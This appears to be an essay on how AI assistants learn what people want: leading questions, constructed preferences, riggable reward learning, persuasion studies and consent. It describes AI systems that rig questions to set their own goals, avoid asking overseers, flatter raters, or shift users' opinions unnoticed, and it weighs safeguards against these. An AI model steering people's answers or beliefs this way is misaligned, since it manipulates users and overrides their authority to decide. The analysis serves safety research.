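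The robot helped most with people who repeated successes and switched after failures. This is a poor way to learn alone, because such a person abandons even the best option after one bad result. But the robot can infer from her choices exactly how each round went, so it can do the learning for her. Together they did almost as well as the best unaided learner. So a person's frank reaction to each meal can be more useful to an assistant than her considered view of which restaurant she prefers.

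All the people in these experiments were simulated, and real learners are more complicated. A robot that expected the wrong style of learning often did harm. The model also assumes that the value of each option is fixed before anyone tries it, which is plausible for a plate of noodles but less so for moving abroad or having a child. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these transformative experiences because they can change what a person cares about, so trying one may change the preference it was supposed to reveal.

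### Treating an unformed value as known

The usual assumption in assistance games is that the human already knows the goal. In *Learning "known" information when the information is not actually known*, Stuart Armstrong argues that this assumption is harmless in many situations but disastrous if a powerful AI relies on it completely.

He imagines an AI that asks a man what he really wants. The man says money, and when the AI asks if he is sure, he says yes. If the AI believes that people know their own goals, it will accept this answer and try to get him as much money as possible.

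Armstrong thinks it is more accurate to say that people have many partial models of the world, with clear preferences inside each. In the situations the man is used to, money brings comfort and respect, so "money" is a fair summary of what he wants. He has never had to decide what he would want if money came without comfort or respect. An AI that understood this would keep questioning him, perhaps asking how he would feel if he had a great deal of money but couldn't buy anything and everyone despised him. He and the AI would then put together his overall goal from many such answers, though Armstrong accepts that the attempt might fail.

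A defender of assistance games could reply that the man does have a goal but described it badly. An AI with a good model of how people talk would treat "money" as a usually incomplete answer and ask the same follow-up questions. The two views therefore lead to much the same behaviour in his case, but they differ about when the AI should stop asking. If it is looking for an existing goal, it can stop once his answers fit only one. If he is still forming the goal, consistent answers may show only that he is sticking to what he said first.

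The anchoring experiments show a weakness in Armstrong's remedy. The AI has to choose which imaginary situations to raise and in what order, and the man's conclusions may depend on both choices.

### What asking, inferring and trying can each do

| | Asking | Inferring | Letting the person try it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misreported want** | Works, if the assistant asks in more than one way | Can correct a bad answer using past choices | Shows which answer was right |
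| **Altered want** | Finds the new want, not the old one | Can recover the old want from earlier records | Shows whether the new want lasts |
| **Constructed preference** | Helps the person form one, but influences the result | Can predict her answer or her enjoyment, but finds no existing want | Gives her experience to base a preference on |

An assistant rarely knows which row applies, but it can look for signs. It could ask the woman to choose between two hotels and, separately, what she would pay for each. If her answers conflict, it can point this out. Like the six students who readily changed an answer, she may see at once which one was a mistake. If she stands by both, she probably has no single ranking of the hotels, and the assistant shouldn't act as if she does.

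How the assistant presents the options also affects the answer. Ariely and colleagues describe an experiment with two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged a single candidate rated the first more highly, while people who saw both preferred the second, because it was hard to tell whether 1,000 jobs was a lot without something to compare it with. An assistant that shows hotels side by side will often get a better-informed answer than one that shows them one at a time.

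Inference has an advantage when asking a question might change what someone wants. The woman's two years of bookings, made before anyone asked her about river views, show what she chose without prompting. But greater intelligence helps less than one might expect when the question creates the preference. An assistant might predict perfectly that she would offer $16 for a keyboard after one question and $56 after another, and still have no reason to treat either figure as what the keyboard is worth to her.

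A trial works well when it is low-risk and easy to reverse, such as eating at a new restaurant, using a different email filter for a week or spending a weekend in a city where the user might take a job. She might have a bad evening at the restaurant, but the assistant can learn from her reaction without first suggesting a number that could sway her. With marriage or emigration, she can try only a small part of what she is choosing. For these choices, the assistant can describe the options fully, raise considerations on both sides and give her time, but its questions will still help form the preference it later acts on.

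## When the asker can choose the answer by choosing the question

A woman is flying to Lisbon for the weekend, and her assistant has to book either an early flight or a late one. If it asked, "Would you like the early flight, so that you have the whole afternoon there?", she would say yes, and it would book the early flight. If it asked, "Would you mind leaving home at five in the morning for the early flight?", she would also say yes, and it would book the late one. If the assistant can predict both replies, it chooses her flight by choosing which question to ask.

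Suppose she would say yes to the question about the afternoon whether she leaned slightly towards the early flight or the late one. Her yes then gives the assistant no information about which flight she wants, so its probabilities don't change. More generally, an answer cannot provide more information, on average, than the assistant's uncertainty about what the answer will be. An assistant that is 98% sure of a yes can expect to gain at most 0.14 bits, and one that is certain gains none.

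An assistant may also foresee a reply because it knows what she wants. If she has always hated early starts, she will turn down the early flight however the assistant words the question. Asking her is again uninformative, but harmless. The assistant can tell the two cases apart by predicting her replies to several fair wordings. If the predictions differ, it already knows that she has no settled view and that any single reply will mostly reflect the wording. Someone who sees only a record that she agreed to the early flight cannot know this.

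In a scene from the BBC comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, a civil servant shows a colleague how a pollster can get the same person both to support and to oppose national service. The polling company Ipsos put his questions to 2,158 British adults in February 2024, as described in its *Yes Prime Minister, questionnaire design matters*. Half of them first answered questions about such things as teenage crime and discipline in schools, and the other half about the danger of war and "giving young people guns and teaching them how to kill". Ipsos' *Yes, Prime Minister* (2024) reports that 45% of the first group said yes when asked if they were in favour of bringing back national service, and 38% said no. In the second group, 48% said yes when asked if they would oppose it, and 34% said no.

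The majority view switched, but the two halves differed by only about ten percentage points, so most people would probably have given the same verdict either way. Some of the gap may come from people's tendency to say yes to whatever a pollster asks. An assistant that predicts individuals well might be able to tell which respondents would switch, which a pollster can't do.

### When a learner gains by steering

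In an assistance game, the assistant gains nothing by steering the person's answer, because its reward depends on what the person wants, and a misleading answer doesn't change that. A machine does have an incentive to steer the answer when its goal is whatever people tell it, because it can then influence which goal it is given.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd example. A machine assigns a 50% probability to each of two possibilities, that it ought to bake cakes and that it ought to kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it has worked out that its programmers will say "cake" if it asks them.

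- If it asks, it will value only cakes. It will bake one and score 1.
- If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided and cause three deaths, which score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

So the AI doesn't ask. If its options were instead to bake three cakes or cause one death, asking would score 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would go to some trouble to get the programmers' answer.

The machine's mistake is that it knows what the answer would be but does not adjust its values accordingly. Someone who is sure that tomorrow's newspaper will report an election result should believe the result today. Armstrong turns this into a condition that he calls "conservation of expected ethics". For every action open to the machine, including asking and staying silent, and for every possible goal u,

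E[ P(u is correct) after the action ] = P(u is correct) now

The machine in the example breaks this rule, because asking would predictably raise the probability of "cake" from 50% to 100%.

Even this condition is not enough. Suppose the machine will find out later whether cakes or deaths are easier to produce, and expects its programmers to say that the right goal is whichever is harder. That answer favours neither goal on average, so it satisfies the condition. But it lowers the machine's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so the machine will avoid getting that answer. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact the machine might learn, but says he does not know how to build such a machine.

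He also describes a simpler design that compensates the machine whenever its goal changes, by a fixed amount that cancels what it expected to gain or lose from the change. The machine then has no reason to rig a question, but it also has no reason to ask one. It would also give up anything it might value after the change for a tiny gain beforehand.

Leading questions are one of several methods Armstrong lists. A machine could also question someone when they are tired, use a word they understand differently, or pick a hypothetical case that brings out the reaction it needs. It could also choose whom to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, so the child can choose a career by choosing which parent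 to ask. The paper calls a learning process like this *riggable*. If both parents were certain to agree, asking either one would reveal a fact that the child could not influence, and the process would be *uninfluenceable*.

In one test, a simulated robot moved around a small grid where collecting money was worth 10 to a banker and collecting a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor. When both parents would have said "doctor", the robot avoided them and took the money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure, which still gave the banker's goal half the weight, but its score was −0.1 under the goal its parents would have given it.

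Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by tying the goal to something the machine cannot affect. A machine told to pursue the goal that somebody will write down in an hour's time has a reason to write the goal itself. Telling it to pursue the goal that person would have written if nobody had switched the machine on removes that reason. But developers must define all this precisely in advance. If people can correct the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable.

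### Which version of the person to serve

A machine that can change what people want, not only what they say, raises a further problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant has to decide whether to follow her earlier instruction or her new one.

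The question is harder if the assistant itself caused the change. Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of sequential decisions so that the person's reward function can change at each step, partly because of what the machine does. In one of their examples, a system can turn Bob into a believer by showing him conspiracy theories. At the start he hates the idea and rates the first step at minus 100. Once he believes, he rates every further step at plus 100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, converting him produces the highest total over any period of three or more steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time work roughly like this.

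Judging everything by the person's final view is worse, because the system can ignore all earlier objections. Researchers have compared this to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because people rate a response after reading it. A chatbot may therefore learn to flatter its raters or hide information from them.

They examine eight possible targets. Each one either rewards influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the machine often has to do nothing. The most cautious target lets the machine act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no machine at all. In Bob's case, the machine may never show him a conspiracy theory, which seems right. But a tutor or therapist who had to satisfy every version of a client might never start. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because people manage to help each other acceptably without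 solving this problem.

### How far language models shift opinions

These arguments matter in practice only if machines can persuade people. The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted people's views by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

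One part of the study resembles choosing a question to get a particular answer. A second model was trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each possible message would change a person's mind. At every turn, it picked the most promising of at least 12 candidates. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models but only 0.6 to that of leading commercial ones, perhaps because their candidate messages were too alike. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point on average. Instructing them to supply facts and evidence worked much better, although it also made their claims less accurate. Models that used deep canvassing, a technique built around asking people questions and listening to them, persuaded fewer people than models given no technique. So in 2025, models were more persuasive when they gave people facts and evidence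 than when they relied on well-chosen questions. But many people have held their political opinions for years, and someone with no view about morning flights may be easier to steer.

Models can shift opinions without being told to persuade. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied 616 people's opinions on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Some talked aloud with GPT-4o about the question for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their views without talking to an AI. Participants rated their opinion from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far) before and after.

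| What the researchers told the model | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Maintain that feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 |
| Nothing about which side to take | −0.37 |
| Maintain that feminism has gone too far | +0.38 |

The model with no assigned side moved people towards "not far enough", probably because its training had left it leaning that way. An assistant may therefore steer people without anyone planning it. Participants found the model about equally persuasive in all three conditions, so their impressions were a poor guide to how much it had changed their minds. The model used leading questions more often when arguing "too far" than when arguing "not far enough", but changed opinions less. Frantzi and colleagues tested only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

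A model can shift people's opinions without holding a conversation. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write about public issues with a program whose suggestions for finishing their sentences favoured one side. Across two experiments with 2,582 people, the opinions participants gave afterwards moved towards that side. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, and few people noticed the influence, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that neither warning people beforehand nor telling them afterwards reduced the shift.

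*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI also have sizeable effects on political behaviour, which matters because people may state a new opinion without acting on it.

### Safeguards and their weaknesses

The assistant could ask in more than one way and act only if the answers agree. Pollsters have good reason to compare wordings. When YouGov asked neutrally whether Britain should leave the European Convention on Human Rights, 20% said yes. A wording that favoured leaving raised this by 18 points. But an assistant that can foresee one answer can usually foresee two, and could pick two wordings that produce the same answer. The answers may also agree because people try to be consistent with their first one, as the experiments on anchoring showed.

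Someone else could check the wording of the questions. *SparkMe* (2026) audits an AI interviewer by counting a question as leading if it introduces new content, contains a presupposition or passes judgement on the previous reply. This test would flag the question about five in the morning, but also many useful questions, since an assistant often has to mention something the person hasn't thought of. It would also miss an assistant that worded every question neutrally but influenced the answer by choosing when to ask or which parent to ask.

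*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) notes that AI interviewers can shuffle both their questions and the answers on offer. In a poll of thousands of people, the effects of order then roughly cancel out, but a single user hears only one order and is still affected by it. Shuffling still helps that user because it stops the assistant from choosing the order that suits it, but it doesn't affect which questions the assistant asks. British polling companies must publish all the relevant questions in a poll in the order they asked them, and an assistant could keep a similar record for its user. The record would be more useful if it included the wordings that the assistant considered and rejected.

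**Scoring by prior preferences.** Developers could judge the assistant by what the person wanted before talking to it, so that it gains nothing by changing their mind. Carroll and colleagues show two ways this can go wrong. It can lock people into their old preferences, for instance when a therapy chatbot keeps encouraging the unhealthy habits of thought that a client approved of at the first session. It can also push people into lives they dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and the assistant talks him into becoming one. He turns out to hate it, but the assistant keeps urging him on because his original self would have approved.

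The assistant could instead be scored by what the person would have come to want without it, much like the goal somebody would have written down if the machine had been off. This allows for people changing their minds, but nobody can observe what they would have wanted otherwise. It also gives no credit to an assistant that helps someone reach a better view than they would have reached alone. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a more practical comparison. It tests whether talking to a model changes people's opinions in the same way as deliberative polls, where citizens discuss an issue with each other at length. This separates influence that resembles a fair discussion from influence that doesn't, but only on subjects that have had such a poll. And the assistant can't be scored by the woman's earlier preference about the flight if she had none until the assistant raised it.

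**Inferring without asking.** An assistant that booked the flight from her records alone couldn't sway her with a leading question, but the records may already reflect its influence. If it has chosen her restaurants for two years, her history reflects its choices as well as her tastes. Its actions can also change her without any conversation, as the system that fed Bob conspiracy theories changed him. The information limit remains too, so she will sometimes get the wrong flight. She also loses the chance to decide, which may matter more to her than which flight she gets.

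### When the reply is supposed to change something

At a wedding, the registrar asks a question even though everyone in the room knows the answer, because the couple are not married until they reply. The philosopher J. L. Austin called such utterances performative, meaning that people do something by saying them. Giving permission works in the same way, since a surgeon may not operate until the patient agrees.

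The argument that a prediction cannot replace such a reply goes as follows:

1. Some actions are acceptable only if a particular person has authorised them.
2. Authorising is something that person does. It is not a fact about her that others can discover.
3. A prediction that she would authorise the action is something the predictor does.
4. So even a perfect prediction leaves the action unauthorised.

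Decisions that a person has not yet made are similar. Suppose the woman with the job offer abroad is still thinking about it, and her assistant is 95% sure that she will accept. If it writes to the employer to accept for her, it makes the decision in her place rather than learning it early, and she can no longer prove the prediction wrong.

In Armstrong and colleagues' simulation, a robot walked over to ask its mother before collecting the money even when it knew she would say "banker", because only her actual answer could determine its goal. It earned 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it could have had by going straight to the money, and the researchers treat the trip as a defect. That is right if her answer is only evidence, but the trip is necessary if the money is hers and the robot needs her permission to take it.

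An assistance game can represent this, because its reward may depend on what the human does as well as on what she wants. Suppose selling the woman's car at a certain price gives a reward of 10 if she has approved the sale and −50 if she hasn't. The assistant is 99% sure that she would approve, and asking her reduces the reward by 1. Selling without asking is then worth −50, while asking is worth 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9. The assistant has a strong reason to ask even though it expects to learn almost nothing, and it would still have one if it were 100% sure.

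### Presumed consent

One objection is that people act on presumed consent all the time. Doctors operate on unconscious accident victims without waiting for a signature. Several countries treat adults as willing organ donors unless they have opted out. A guest who finishes the milk doesn't wake the host to ask. On this view, if consent exists to protect what people want, a sufficiently reliable prediction protects it just as well, and asking wastes everyone's time. An assistant that needed fresh permission to archive each email would be useless, and its user would soon approve every request without reading it.

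Much of this is right, but some of the permission in these cases is real. Someone who tells an assistant to tidy her inbox has authorised thousands of small actions in advance. The assistant still has to judge which actions she meant to include, and it can do that by inference. But her request doesn't authorise it to sell her car, even if it is sure she would like the price.

The accident victim has not given permission. Doctors presume it because they cannot ask him and waiting could kill him. Once he wakes up, they have to ask, and if they know he has refused a treatment, they may not presume that he wants it. This suggests that presumed consent can replace actual consent only when actual consent is unavailable. Presuming consent is easiest to justify when the person cannot answer in time, when nearly everyone would agree, or when the action is easy to undo. A more accurate predictor can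 justify it in more cases, especially for patients who will never wake up. It does less to justify it for a woman who is awake and can be asked on her phone. If an assistant sells people's cars whenever it is 99% sure they would consent, one person in a hundred will lose a car they meant to keep.

The harder problem is that the assistant values a yes, so it has a reason to get one. In the car example, her approval is worth 60 to the assistant however it words the question. A yes obtained by a trick has little authority, and people may say yes too easily even when they aren't tricked. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant to make everyday plans, such as choosing a flat or having a lock fitted. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three plans each person received broke a requirement listed on the screen,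 for instance by offering a lock in two weeks when the person needed it within one.

People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the plans unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group. They had some reason to accept more, because their plans took account of their answers. But they also accepted more of the faulty plans (52% against 39%) and spent less time reviewing each plan (55 seconds against 81). They accepted 60% of the faulty plans when the mistake was in a part they had been asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Even an honest question can therefore make people less careful about what they approve afterward.

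When an assistant expects different wordings to get different answers, it can include what it knows in the question. It could tell the woman that the early flight gives her an afternoon in Lisbon but means leaving home at five, and that she seems likely to care about both. It may still guess her answer correctly, but she will choose the flight herself after seeing both considerations that could have swayed her.
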